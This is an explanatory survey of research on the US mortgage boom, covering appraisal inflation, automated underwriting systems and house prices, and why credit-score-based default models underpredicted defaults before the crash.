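The result depends on how many applications low appraisals are assumed to have ended, as Demiroglu and James had warned. Official denials may not include borrowers who gave up after a low appraisal. When Kruger and Maturana counted every withdrawn refinancing application as such a case, 17.5% of applications dropped out, and selection produced nearly the whole average gap. But selection did not reproduce the pattern of individual gaps. In the simulation without bias or selection, roughly 37% of refinancing appraisals were more than 8% below the AVM value, while the real share was about 21%. Selection would have to remove 37.5% of applications to close that difference, which is implausible.

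This second test is weaker than it looks because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve. If they bunch more closely around zero, fewer appraisals will be far below the AVM value, with or without bias. A uniform upward shift of 5.4% would explain only about 9 points of the 16-point difference. The rest may come from uneven inflation of the appraisals or from the shape of the errors.

Kruger and Maturana also looked at New Century loan applications that never became loans, and found little sign that lenders were rejecting low appraisals. In the failed purchase applications, 70% of the appraisals equaled the price exactly, and almost none were below it. But Conklin and his colleagues note that low appraisals often never reached the lender. Mortgage brokers arranged 89% of the loans in their New Century sample, and they could drop the deal or try another appraiser first. In some of the failed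 applications, the loan officer may also have entered a value before any appraisal took place.

Discarding low appraisals still cannot explain why 45% of appraisals matched the price to the dollar, because the remaining values would be spread smoothly at and above the price. The distinction matters less to a bond investor, because the loan-to-value ratio is understated whether an appraiser raised the value or a broker discarded the honest appraisal.

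Two other methods do not use an AVM as the benchmark. Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao compared refinancing appraisals with the price at which the same house later sold, using more than a million pairs of transactions from 1990 to 2011. If an appraiser valued a house at $315,000 and it sold for $330,000 after local prices rose 10%, the appraisal was 5% too high, because the sale price implies an earlier value of $300,000 ($330,000 divided by 1.1). On this measure, appraisals were 4.6% too high for ordinary refinancings and 6.8% too high when the owner took out cash. The loans met Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac standards, so the bias was not confined to the private-label market.

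The other method is close to an experiment. Eriksen and colleagues examined foreclosed homes that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, with no change to the property. One appraiser knew the contract price and the other did not. The values from appraisers who knew the price were 5.7% higher, and those appraisers had chosen different comparable sales and adjustments to support them.

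The bias is therefore around 5% by three methods with different weaknesses. The published version of the AVM study, *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021), is worded more carefully. Its abstract reports that appraisals were 5% higher than AVM values on average, where the 2018 abstract called them "biased upward" by that amount.

### Who priced the risk

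Lenders seem to have known that appraisals were inflated. Kruger and Maturana found that refinancings with a round loan-to-value ratio (LTV) were 9.4 percentage points more likely to fall more than 90 days behind, against an average of 30.2%, and that lenders charged about 0.19 percentage points more interest on them. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that interest rates made up for 60% to 90% of the bias. They suggest that a lender might knowingly accept an inflated appraisal because regulators and loan buyers capped the LTV, usually at 100%, and the appraisal let the lender exceed the cap without breaking the written rule.

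Bond prices show no such adjustment. Across 694 loan pools, an average appraisal gap 2.4 points wider was associated with losses about 0.9 points higher, on an average loss of 20.4%. But the interest paid on the bonds did not vary with the gap, and the cushion protecting AAA investors hardly did. Kruger and Maturana conclude that investors did not know about the bias and were not compensated for it. *Appraisal Inflation and Private Mortgage Securitization (2021)* finds that, at important loan-to-value cutoffs, refinancings that lenders sold had over 3% more appraisal inflation than those they kept.

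Willen and his colleagues argue that investors were not fooled. According to a companion post on the Atlanta Fed's blog (2013), documents from the time repeatedly show that investors were aware of the risks in loans to people with bad credit histories. The claims that investors were fooled and that they were not may both be partly right. An investor who assumed that every appraisal was 5% too high would have priced the average pool correctly but still paid too much for the worst ones. Investors could not identify those pools because lenders and banks typically used AVM values for their own checks and did not disclose them.

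Whether disclosure would have helped depends on how much an AVM adds, and the evidence from refinancings is less favorable to the models. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, studied 9 million refinancing appraisals submitted to one of the two government-sponsored companies from 2013 to 2017. They found that LTVs from appraisals and AVMs ranked loans by default risk about equally well. Their explanation is that the bias in the appraisals and the noise in the AVM values roughly cancel out. For purchase loans from 2013 to 2015, they cite work by Calem and colleagues in which the AVM was the better guide around the LTV cutoffs that lenders use to set terms.

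This finding is weak evidence about the boom years, because the loans were made after reforms had reduced the bias, and they met stricter standards than the loans in the bond pools. Ranking loans by risk can also miss a bias that all the appraisals share. If every appraisal is 5% too high, the order of the loans from safest to riskiest barely changes, but the whole pool has less collateral than the investor thinks.

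### The 2009 code of conduct

The reforms began with the Home Valuation Code of Conduct, which applied from May 2009 to loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Freddie Mac, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the New York attorney general drafted it. The code separated appraisers from the loan officers who earned money when a loan closed. Many lenders complied by ordering appraisals through appraisal management companies, which choose the appraiser on the lender's behalf.

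The code expired in 2010, but its main ideas survived in that year's financial reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and in the two companies' rules. Fannie Mae's version bars anyone acting for the lender from requesting a particular value or threatening to withhold future work. The rules do not cover every source of pressure. Kruger and Maturana report anecdotes of management companies pressuring appraisers much as lenders had, and appraisers still compete for work from the management companies.

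Studies generally find that the code helped. Conklin and his colleagues cite estimates as high as a 45% reduction in bias. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little summarize a study by Ding and Nakamura that found a smaller effect, with appraisals at least 2.1 percentage points more likely to come in low under the code.

Appraisals for purchases and refinancings have since diverged. In a refinancing, the rules forbid telling the appraiser what value the owner or loan officer has put on the application. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that about 7.5% of appraisals still equaled that figure, which suggests that some appraisers learned it anyway. These loans had only a few extra defaults. In a purchase, the appraiser still receives the contract, and over 90% of appraisals from 2013 to 2017 were at or above the contract price. The difference suggests that pressure from loan officers was only part of the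 problem, and that knowing the price was enough to bias a valuation towards it.

### Inflated appraisals and the price boom

A 5% bias is small compared with the fall in house prices. If the appraisal on the $225,000 example loan was 5% too high, the true LTV was 83.8% instead of 79.8%. The national fall in prices would leave the loan at 115% of the home's value, rather than 110% with an accurate appraisal. The proportion appears similar in the bond data. If the link between appraisal gaps and pool losses is causal, removing the entire gap would have cut average losses by about 1.7 points out of 20.4.

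The timing of inflated appraisals does not fit a simple story in which they did more damage indirectly, by helping to push prices up. An earlier draft, Kruger and Maturana's *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market* (2017), gives the gap between appraisals and model valuations by year. For refinancings it was already 8.4% in 2001, fell to about 4.1% in 2003 to 2005, when prices were rising fastest, and reached 10.5% in 2007. For purchases it stayed between 2.5% and 4.7% throughout. A gap that existed before the boom and did not grow during it cannot by itself explain the boom. Willen and his colleagues make the same point about false claims that the owner would live in the home, which rose only from about 11% of loans in 2002 to 13% in 2006.

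Surprisingly, refinancing appraisals exceeded AVM values by more in the ZIP codes where prices rose least between 2001 and 2007 (8.4%) than in those where they rose most (3.0%). Rising prices may have made inflated appraisals unnecessary, because an owner whose house had just gained 20% could reach a loan-to-value ratio of 80% without one. But the feedback loop between valuations and sale prices may also have raised AVM values where prices rose most, hiding some of the bias. The AVM comparison alone cannot separate these two explanations.

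Other evidence does connect dishonest lending with house prices. *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) found that prices rose 75% more from 2003 to 2006 in ZIP codes with a high concentration of misreporting lenders than in other ZIP codes. If prices elsewhere rose 20%, for example, a 75% larger rise would be 35%. Prices in the same ZIP codes then fell 90% more than elsewhere from 2007 to 2012.

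That study ranked lenders by how often they failed to report a second mortgage on the same home, as Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2018) explain in *What Drove the 2003–2006 House Price Boom and Subsequent Collapse?* It did not test appraisals. Lenders that hid second mortgages probably tolerated other abuses, including false incomes, so the 75% is better read as an effect of lax lending in general. A lender could also have moved into areas where it expected prices to rise, in which case the boom would explain the lending.

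The 2018 paper addresses that possibility by comparing four measures of easy credit with three measures of speculation, all as of 2002, across ZIP codes within the same metropolitan area. Only the market shares of subprime lenders and of the worst misreporting lenders tracked prices consistently in both the boom and the bust. The share of buyers who did not plan to live in the home tracked prices in the boom but not in the bust.

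The test also uses areas where builders could easily add houses, so extra demand led to more homes instead of higher prices. The presence of subprime and misreporting lenders was followed by more sales in these areas too, but prices did not rise more than elsewhere. Lenders chasing price gains would have had little reason to expand there. In ZIP codes with almost none of the worst lenders and no sign of inflated incomes, prices rose modestly and then barely fell.

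An American Economic Association feature on a 2021 article by Griffin reports a starker pattern, with prices falling 44.6% on average between 2007 and 2010 in California ZIP codes where more than 15% of loans were misreported. That comparison is weaker because it compares different parts of a large state, which differed in many ways besides their lenders.

These studies come from a small group of researchers, and Griffin owns a consulting firm that works on mortgage fraud and another that is a party to lawsuits against banks over mortgage bonds. Other economists, including Adelino, Schoar and Severino, attribute the boom mainly to buyers' optimism about prices and regard false incomes as unimportant. Comparing ZIP codes within a city cannot show why prices rose across the country. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out speculation as a cause, since they may have measured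 it less well than credit.

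## Automated underwriting and the house price boom of the 1990s

Automated underwriting systems are one possible cause of the national rise in house prices because they reached lenders across the country. This software takes the details of a mortgage application and recommends whether to approve it. Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter both went on general release in 1995. By 2000, more than half of the loans that each company bought had gone through its system. Economists broadly agree that the software let some people borrow more, but disagree about whether it pushed up house prices.

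### From copying underwriters to predicting default

In the early 1990s underwriters compared each application with a list of cutoffs, which usually limited housing payments to 28% of income and all debt payments to 36%. An application that met every cutoff was easy to approve. For the rest, the underwriter had to judge whether, for example, a large down payment made up for a high debt-to-income ratio (DTI).

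Lenders first tried to computerize the judgment of human underwriters. In 1991 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began work on a system called CLUES, whose developers derived its rules by observing expert underwriters. Countrywide had run short of qualified underwriters during an earlier refinancing boom. According to *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025), it wanted each employee to handle more loans and did not set out to change its lending standards.

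The developers found that underwriters did not work through a file step by step, and called the process "intuitive rather than scientific" (quoted in Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*). A program that copies underwriters also copies their mistakes. Mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters saw enough of them to learn how much a high debt-to-income ratio or a small down payment mattered.

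Freddie Mac used statistics on how past loans had performed to write underwriting rules, which Loan Prospector applied from its pilot in 1994. Fannie Mae ran a similar pilot of Desktop Underwriter, but at first the system only encoded the company's existing manual guidelines. Both systems sped up underwriting, but only Loan Prospector changed the standards at that stage.

For most loans, Loan Prospector returned either "accept", which meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis, or "caution", which sent it to a human underwriter. Freddie Mac's manual rules had been public, but it kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, so lenders acted on recommendations without being able to check the reasons. In mid-2000, after complaints from borrowers and lenders, the two companies described their formulas in outline. Freddie Mac listed 14 factors, including DTI, but the three most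 important were the borrower's equity, the type of loan and the credit scores.

### Why the debt-to-income ratio lost weight

Foote and colleagues open with an example that two advocates of automated underwriting published in 1996. Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Gainesville, Georgia, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The mortgage payments would take nearly 45% of her income, or about $700 a month. The usual 28% limit would have capped her payments at about $443, enough for a loan less than two-thirds as large. The automated system approved her application, and the whole process took three days.

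Statistical models supported such approvals because DTI did little to predict default once the models accounted for down payments and credit history. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those above 660. A Federal Reserve study in 1996 described the link between initial DTI and default as weak at best. In July 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders that a score of 720 or more could offset a DTI somewhat above its traditional limits, even when a person underwrote the loan.

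Default typically takes both a loss of income and a house worth less than the loan, because a borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. A low debt-to-income ratio helps when income falls by a tenth, but it does little when income stops altogether.

Freddie Mac gave underwriters a one-page form that added or subtracted risk units for each feature of a loan. A loan with a total of 15 or less passed. A debt-to-income ratio (DTI) above 50.5% added 30 units, enough to fail a loan by itself, but a FICO score above 790 subtracted 16. A borrower with that DTI and FICO score, a 10% down payment, and two or three months of savings therefore scored 14 and passed. A borrower with the same down payment and savings, a DTI below 32.6%, and a FICO score of 640 scored 17 and failed.

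Loan Prospector approved loans at higher debt-to-income ratios (DTIs) than the old guidelines allowed. A 1996 newspaper report, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite, described approvals at DTIs as high as 72%. In the early years, these approvals generally went to borrowers with strong credit, large down payments or substantial savings.

Default models estimate the risk of one loan at a time and take house prices as given. But a limit on borrowing relative to income also restrains how much all buyers together can bid for houses. Data on individual defaults collected while most lenders still applied the limit could not show what would happen to prices once most of them relaxed it.

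### Comparing the first users of the two systems

To estimate that effect, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared nine lenders that were using Loan Prospector when it went on sale to about twice as many that had started with Desktop Underwriter. Both groups automated at the same time, so a difference between them should reflect Loan Prospector's new rules.

The comparison would be misleading if lenders that already wanted to lend more freely had chosen Loan Prospector. Lenders seem to have mostly chosen the system of the company they already sold to. Before the release, 51% of the loans that early Loan Prospector users sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac went to Freddie Mac, compared with 24% for the Desktop Underwriter group.

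The national lending records did not include DTI in the 1990s, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used the loan-to-income ratio, the loan divided by annual income. They counted a loan as high if it exceeded 2.5 times income. At 1995 interest rates, payments, taxes and insurance on a loan of that size took about 27% of income, and modest other debts would bring the total to the old 36% limit.

After adopting Loan Prospector, early users made about 18% more of these high loans than the comparison group. Such loans had been 15% of the market, so the increase was about 3 percentage points. Middle- and high-income borrowers also borrowed more relative to their incomes. A separate set of loan records, which did include debt-to-income ratios, showed a similar loosening, at first only for borrowers who put down at least 20%.

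Johnson and Tzur-Ilan then compared house prices across counties. In counties where early users of Loan Prospector had a market share 3.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, prices rose by an extra 1.5 percentage points between 1993 and 1997. The gap widened for several more years. After 2000, prices in these counties grew more slowly than elsewhere, as would be expected if other lenders were catching up.

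Counties with many early Desktop Underwriter users showed a smaller price effect that was not statistically significant. Automation had cut the time from application to decision by only about two days on average. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan conclude that the new rules raised prices and that automation by itself did not. The insignificant estimate does not, however, rule out a small effect from automation.

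### How much of the national rise

In the abstract of the January 2025 version, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan write that the rollout can explain more than half of the growth in US house prices between 1993 and 2002. In the introduction they put the effect at about 24%, or around three quarters of the rise in real prices. Both figures come from one calculation:

national price effect = Σ (share of the market adopting in year t) × (price response after 2002 − t years)

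If house prices would rise 30% within four years of every lender adopting the new rules, then lenders with 20% of the market adopting them in 1998 would add 6 percentage points to the national rise by 2002. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan added up such contributions using the two companies' reported usage, and counted Desktop Underwriter from the late 1990s, when Fannie Mae gave it similar rules.

The result depends on how long the price response keeps growing. If it stops growing after two years, the rollout explains 44% of real price growth. If it grows for four years or more, the rollout explains between 71% and 77%. "Around three quarters" therefore applies to the longer responses, while "more than half" roughly summarizes the whole range, although the lowest estimate is below half.

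The larger uncertainty comes from extrapolating to full adoption. The early users of Loan Prospector made only 2.9% of loans in the average county. By 1996, prices were about 1% higher where these lenders' market share was 3.6 percentage points higher, which implies a rise of roughly 30% if every loan went through the system. No county came close to that level of use. Looser lending nationwide could also push up interest rates, which would limit the effect on prices, unless investors supplied more money for mortgages. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan think investors did, but they describe their assumptions as strong.

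They revised the paper in May 2026 as *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, with different samples and more cautious conclusions.

| | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in high loan-to-income lending | About 18% | About 10% |
| Areas compared for prices | Counties | ZIP codes |
| Extra price growth where early users' share was one standard deviation higher | 1.5 points by 1997 | 1.8% by 1996 |
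| Implied national price effect | About 24%, 1993–2002 | 16%, 1993–2005 |

The revised paper's abstract no longer includes the claim about more than half of price growth, and the paper now says only that the systems could have played some role in the early boom. The credit estimate has fallen with each version. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2024) put it at around 30% in an earlier draft. But the evidence that the effect exists is now stronger. The revised paper finds almost no change for government-insured loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae, where Loan Prospector's rules should have mattered little. It also finds no price effect around similar lenders that were not early adopters.

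### Looser rules or rising expectations

Foote and colleagues agree that technology loosened income limits in the 1990s, but they do not think it caused the boom of the 2000s. For each year, they estimated the link between the size of a new mortgage and the borrower's income:

ln(loan) = α + β·ln(income)

If β is 1, a household with 10% more income takes out a loan about 10% larger. Relaxing income limits should lower β, because it should help low-income households most and make their loans grow faster than other households' loans. Incomes on mortgage applications were often inflated during the boom, so Foote and colleagues used census incomes for the borrower's neighborhood instead. They checked the results against a government survey of about 35,000 recent buyers.

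In both sources, β fell through the 1990s and held steady in the 2000s, when loans grew by similar proportions at every income level. Foote and colleagues infer that widespread optimism about house prices drove the growth in the 2000s. Buyers at all income levels wanted larger loans, and lenders who expected prices to keep rising were willing to make them. In their account, the loosening of the 1990s mainly helped young people with some college education, who had low incomes but good prospects, to buy homes sooner.

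They also concluded that the new technology had little effect on house prices in the 1990s, partly because prices did not rise faster in low-income areas. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan answer that the early Loan Prospector users lent more at every income level, so an effect on prices need not have appeared mainly in poorer areas. They also argue that the systems spread too slowly for an effect to show in 1995. Less than a quarter of eligible loans went through either system in the first half of 1997, and use jumped only with the refinancing boom of 1998. In late 1995 a Loan Prospector approval cost about $400, and neither company accepted the other's recommendations.

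This makes the fall in β harder to explain, because Loan Prospector would not have changed β much if it increased borrowing about equally at all incomes. Something else may have helped low-income borrowers. It may have been the two companies' affordable-lending programs, though Foote and colleagues doubt that policy explains all of the fall, because β stayed low after the policy goals changed. Or the underwriting systems may have become more generous to low-income borrowers after the years that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared.

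The evidence for the 2000s favors Foote and colleagues in one respect, because the riskiest loans mostly did not go through these systems. According to *Automated Underwriting*, a December 2006 blog post on Credit Slips, lenders typically still underwrote "B and C" subprime loans by hand. The default models for subprime bond pools were separate from Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter.

But Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that looser rules can also make loans grow in proportion to income, so that pattern no longer settles the question. The two explanations, looser rules and optimism about prices, may be connected. To explain why prices kept diverging for years after adoption, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan built a model in which households expect recent price growth to continue. The model reproduced the divergence when households gave the latest year's growth a weight of only about 10%. Looser rules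 in the 1990s could therefore have encouraged some of the optimism that Foote and colleagues blame for the 2000s boom.

### Human underwriters against the software

In *A Call for Judgment* (2010), the business scholar Amar Bhidé objects to centralized lending models in general. He argues that good lending depends on someone examining each case, with knowledge of the borrower and the local market that no database holds. Centralized models replaced many of these case-by-case decisions with a formula based on past data.

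Freddie Mac had already tested part of this claim. Some time after 1994 it bought about 1,000 loans through one of its affordable-lending programs, and its quality reviewers then found that the loans fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them with the one-page form in a few hours. Human underwriters then took six months to review all 1,000. Both methods rated about half the loans as good enough to buy, but they often chose different loans.

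Foote and colleagues describe the results that John Straka reported in 2000. Over the first three years, loans that failed the form's test went into foreclosure almost three times as often as loans that passed, and fell 30 days behind nine times as often. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings were "not much better (if better) than flipping coins". Loans that the underwriters rejected performed almost exactly like those they approved.

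Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) used the same group of loans to compare the underwriters with two versions of Loan Prospector. In their results, a delinquency rate of 1.00 is the average for the whole sample, counting loans at least 90 days behind:

| | Share accepted | Delinquency, accepted loans | Delinquency, other loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
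| Loan Prospector, 2000 version | 87.3% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The 1995 version was much better than the underwriters at identifying loans that would go bad. The 2000 version accepted far more loans than the underwriters had, and the loans it accepted still had fewer delinquencies than theirs.

The same figures show that Freddie Mac used the more accurate model to accept loans that the earlier version would have sent for review. Between 1995 and 2000 the delinquency rate among accepted loans more than tripled, from 0.21 to 0.70. If the 2000 version accepted every loan that the 1995 version had accepted, the additional loans went delinquent about 1.2 times as often as the sample average.

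The test addresses only part of Bhidé's argument. Freddie Mac tested its own product on loans from a single program, and a lender had already approved all of them. The underwriters reviewed files without meeting the borrowers, so the test did not measure the local knowledge that Bhidé values. But most lending at a distance already depended on people reading files, and the software was clearly better at that. Human judgment also leaves room for prejudice. Economic Insights (2022), a publication of the Philadelphia Fed, reports that automated underwriting seems to reduce discrimination in mortgage lending without eliminating it.

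Credit Slips pointed out that the software's recommendations are worthless if an underwriter enters false data or ignores warning signs. The borrower's equity was one of Loan Prospector's most important inputs, so an inflated appraisal made a refinancing look safer than it was.

### One rule change for many lenders

A formula's accuracy on individual loans does not show what happens when thousands of lenders use it. Before automation, a change in Fannie Mae's guidelines reached borrowers through many underwriters, who interpreted it differently and could make exceptions. With a shared system, Fannie Mae changes the software and every lender using it applies the new rule.

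Lenders had adopted Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter when it applied the old manual standards. In the late 1990s, Fannie Mae added statistical rules like those in Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, and by early 1999 the two companies were buying loans with very similar distributions of debt-to-income ratios. Lenders that had chosen Desktop Underwriter for its speed also got the looser standards. By 2004, house prices had risen about as much in counties with many early Desktop Underwriter users as in counties with many early Loan Prospector users.

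Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also tested whether shared systems made house prices in different places move together. For each pair of counties, they measured how much more closely linked the lending would be if all the early Loan Prospector users were a single lender:

ΔH = (Σ Sᵢ)(Σ Sⱼ) − Σ SᵢSⱼ

Sᵢ and Sⱼ are each lender's market shares in the two counties, and the sums run over the early users. The last term removes links that already existed because the same lender worked in both counties. If one early user has 10% of the market in the first county and another has 10% in the second, ΔH is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01.

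For a pair of counties like that, the estimate implies that the correlation between annual price changes rose by 27 percentage points in the five years after adoption, for example from 0.40 to 0.67. Most pairs had much weaker links, and a one-standard-deviation increase in ΔH raised the correlation by only about 1 percentage point. Links through Desktop Underwriter showed no effect at first but a positive one once the data extended to 2003, after Fannie Mae had changed its rules.

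Some investors held mortgages from many cities in the hope that prices would not fall everywhere together. A shared underwriting system can make this diversification less effective, even if each loan decision is more accurate than before. It can also spread a correction quickly, because the company that runs it can tighten a bad rule for every user at once.

Lenders now depend on these systems more than they did in the 1990s. In 2023, more than 80% of loans to owner-occupiers buying single-family homes went through the current versions of Loan Prospector or Desktop Underwriter, or through the Federal Housing Administration's scorecard. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems alone handled about two-thirds of all mortgages, including refinancings.

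## Credit scores and failed default forecasts

Automated underwriting relied heavily on credit scores, which ranked borrowers by risk better than human underwriters did. Investors in private-label mortgage securities relied on the same scores, but they also needed to know how many borrowers would default. The models that turned scores into default rates were badly wrong about loans made in the years before the crash. Economists disagree about how much of the error came from the models and how much from a mistaken forecast of house prices.

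### What a credit score predicts

A FICO score ranks borrowers by their chance of a credit problem, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. The score takes no account of income or savings. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) cites research that found scores are about 25% worse at predicting mortgage defaults three to five years ahead than over the first two years.

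No score corresponds to a fixed default rate. To get a rate, a lender has to look at how earlier borrowers with similar scores fared. Default models did this statistically, combining the score with the LTV and other details of the loan. The LTV partly makes up for what the score omits, because people with more savings tend to make larger down payments. A common form is the logistic regression:

P(default) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·FICO + c·LTV))

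The values of b and c determine how far apart the model places safe and risky borrowers, and a sets the overall level. Suppose a lender fits the model in good years, and then a downturn triples every borrower's odds of default. That is the same as adding 1.1 to a and leaving b and c alone. The old model would then compare with events like this:

| Illustrative group | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate |
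|---|---|---|
| High score, low LTV | 2% | 5.8% |
| Middling score and LTV | 5% | 13.6% |
| Low score, high LTV | 10% | 25% |

The model still ranks the three groups correctly, but with 1,000 loans in each group, it forecasts 170 defaults and 444 happen. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, note that a model can separate defaulters from other borrowers well and still predict the overall number of defaults poorly. One common test measures how often the model gives a defaulter a higher risk than a borrower who repays. Doubling every forecast would not change the result, because the test uses only the order of the forecasts.

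A lender that wants to approve the safest half of its applicants only needs to rank them by risk, but a bond investor needs an accurate forecast of the default rate, because the cushion that protects the senior tranches absorbs losses only up to a fixed share of the pool.

### How the same score came to mean a riskier loan

Rajan, Seru and Vig attribute the forecasts' error in the level of defaults to a change in how lenders behaved. They distinguish hard information, such as a FICO score, which anyone can check, from soft information, which an outsider cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that the borrower's job is at risk, or notice that an appraisal looks inflated.

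A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to pay for soft information. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score and LTV, but eighty have a 5% chance of default, twenty have a 40% chance, and a $500 interview distinguishes the two groups. Interviewing everyone costs $50,000. If each default costs the lender $40,000, rejecting the twenty riskier applicants avoids eight expected defaults, worth $320,000.

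If the lender instead sells every loan to investors, the price can depend only on the score, the LTV and other facts that investors can check. Interviews would cost the lender money without raising the price, so it skips them and approves everyone.

A lender that interviews applicants makes 80 loans, of which four default, so a default model fitted to those loans forecasts a rate of 5%. After the lender stops interviewing, it makes 100 loans and 12 default. The applicants and their scores are the same as before, but the model's forecast is less than half the true rate. Refitting the model on both periods gives 16 defaults in 180 loans, or 8.9%, which is still too low.

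This is an instance of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship found in past data can break down when conditions change, because people adjust the behaviour that produced it. Collecting more data from the old period or fitting a more sophisticated model to it does not solve the problem.

Rajan and colleagues tested this account on subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold rose from about 30% to almost 85%. FICO scores and LTVs explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates between loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Interest rates also became more alike among borrowers with the same score, and did so faster at scores below 600, where a loan officer's knowledge should matter most.

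Rajan, Seru and Vig then fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and used it to forecast defaults within two years on later loans. The forecasts were too low for loans made in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew over time. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, but the model had predicted about 6%. House prices were still rising in the two years after those loans were made, so a price fall cannot explain that error. When they repeated the exercise within the early period, forecasting defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero.

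Their account fits an odd result from the early period, when a higher LTV went with slightly fewer defaults among loans with little documentation. This was possibly because lenders had looked more closely at borrowers who offered neither documents nor a large down payment. A model fitted to those loans would predict no added risk from a high LTV, just as lenders stopped checking such borrowers closely.

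The pattern of errors across borrowers is weaker evidence. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high LTVs, as Rajan, Seru and Vig had predicted, but a downturn that triples everyone's odds also produces the largest error in the riskiest group, 15 points against about 4 in the table above, with no change in lending. Their comparison of loans with full and low documentation in largely the same ZIP codes is a better test. From 2003 onward, the model's errors were larger for low-documentation loans, as expected if lenders had stopped looking beyond the paperwork. Even this test assumes that both kinds of borrower were equally exposed to a weaker economy.

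Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. If cheaper funding had led lenders to knowingly accept riskier borrowers, interest rates at a given score should have spread out, but they became more alike. Borrowers might also have learned to inflate their scores before applying. Inflated scores should fall soon after the loan, but such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, for whom the model's errors were smaller.

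The study has two larger gaps. Nobody outside the lender can observe soft information, so Rajan and colleagues inferred its loss from what the other data left unexplained. They also lacked figures on how many loans each lender sold, so they compared years, and much else about the mortgage market changed between 1997 and 2006.

### Model failure without private-label bonds

An and colleagues (2012) found a similar failure using loans made closer together in time. Kiefer and Mayock report that An and colleagues' model, fitted to fixed-rate subprime loans from 2003, underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006 by roughly 40%.

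Both studies used only loans behind private-label bonds, so neither could show whether models also fail where such bonds are rare. Kiefer, an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and Mayock tested this with millions of mortgages of all kinds made from 2004 to 2016. About 42% of first mortgages made in 2006 went into private-label bonds, compared with almost none of those made after 2008.

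They fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to forecast defaults within two years on the loans of every other year. These are some of the results for loans to buy a home:

| Loans used to fit the model | Loans forecast | Error in number of defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 37% too low |
| 2007 | 2008 | 12% too high |
| 2007 | 2015 | 363% too high |
| 2015 | 2007 | More than 84% too low |

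Kiefer and Mayock also gave the models perfect forecasts of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates. This reduced the error for 2007 purchase loans from 37% to 12%, but errors remained large when the fitting and forecast years were further apart. Even with perfect forecasts, a model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42%, although both years came after the private-label market had collapsed. A random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many simple decision rules, usually did worse than the logistic regression.

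Their explanation is that scores and LTVs are stand-ins for the events that cause default, and the link between the two depends on the economy. For example, two buyers of $200,000 homes might borrow $120,000 and $190,000. If prices rise 10%, both can sell and repay, so LTV has little effect in a model fitted to such loans. If prices fall 10%, the second buyer owes $10,000 more than the house is worth, and LTV matters a great deal.

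Among purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with no down payment were an estimated 18 percentage points more likely to default than similar borrowers with an LTV below 60%. For 2016 loans, the gap was 0.9 points. Lenders could use the same FICO scores to rank applicants in both years, but the estimated gap in default risk between the lowest and highest scores shrank from 36 points to 4.8.

Default models also failed when loans were not sold to investors, which weakens the claim that selling loans was the main reason the models failed. Loan sales could still have contributed before 2007. Many of the errors after the crisis were forecasts of too many defaults, because the models had been fitted to data from bad years. Rajan and colleagues found that models forecast too few defaults while house prices were still rising. Kiefer and Mayock's data start in 2004, so they provide little test of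 that finding.

The two explanations lead to different advice about which data to train a model on. If the economic cycle causes the errors, the model should learn from both good and bad years. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on such a mixture generally made the logistic regression more stable. If lenders have changed how they choose borrowers, older loans are misleading, and Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make forecasts worse.

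### The 620 cutoff

Lenders treated a FICO score of 620 as a cutoff, which gave economists another way to test whether selling loans weakened screening. A borrower with a score of 621 is about as risky as one with 619, and if anything slightly safer. If borrowers just above the cutoff default more often, lenders must have treated the two groups differently.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) found a jump in defaults just above a credit score of 620. As The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* explains, they argued that investors used 620 as a rule of thumb when deciding which loans to buy. Lenders spent less time checking borrowers above the line because they could probably sell those loans, but they had reason to be careful below it because they were more likely to keep the loans. On this reading, the jump in defaults measures the effect of selling loans on screening.

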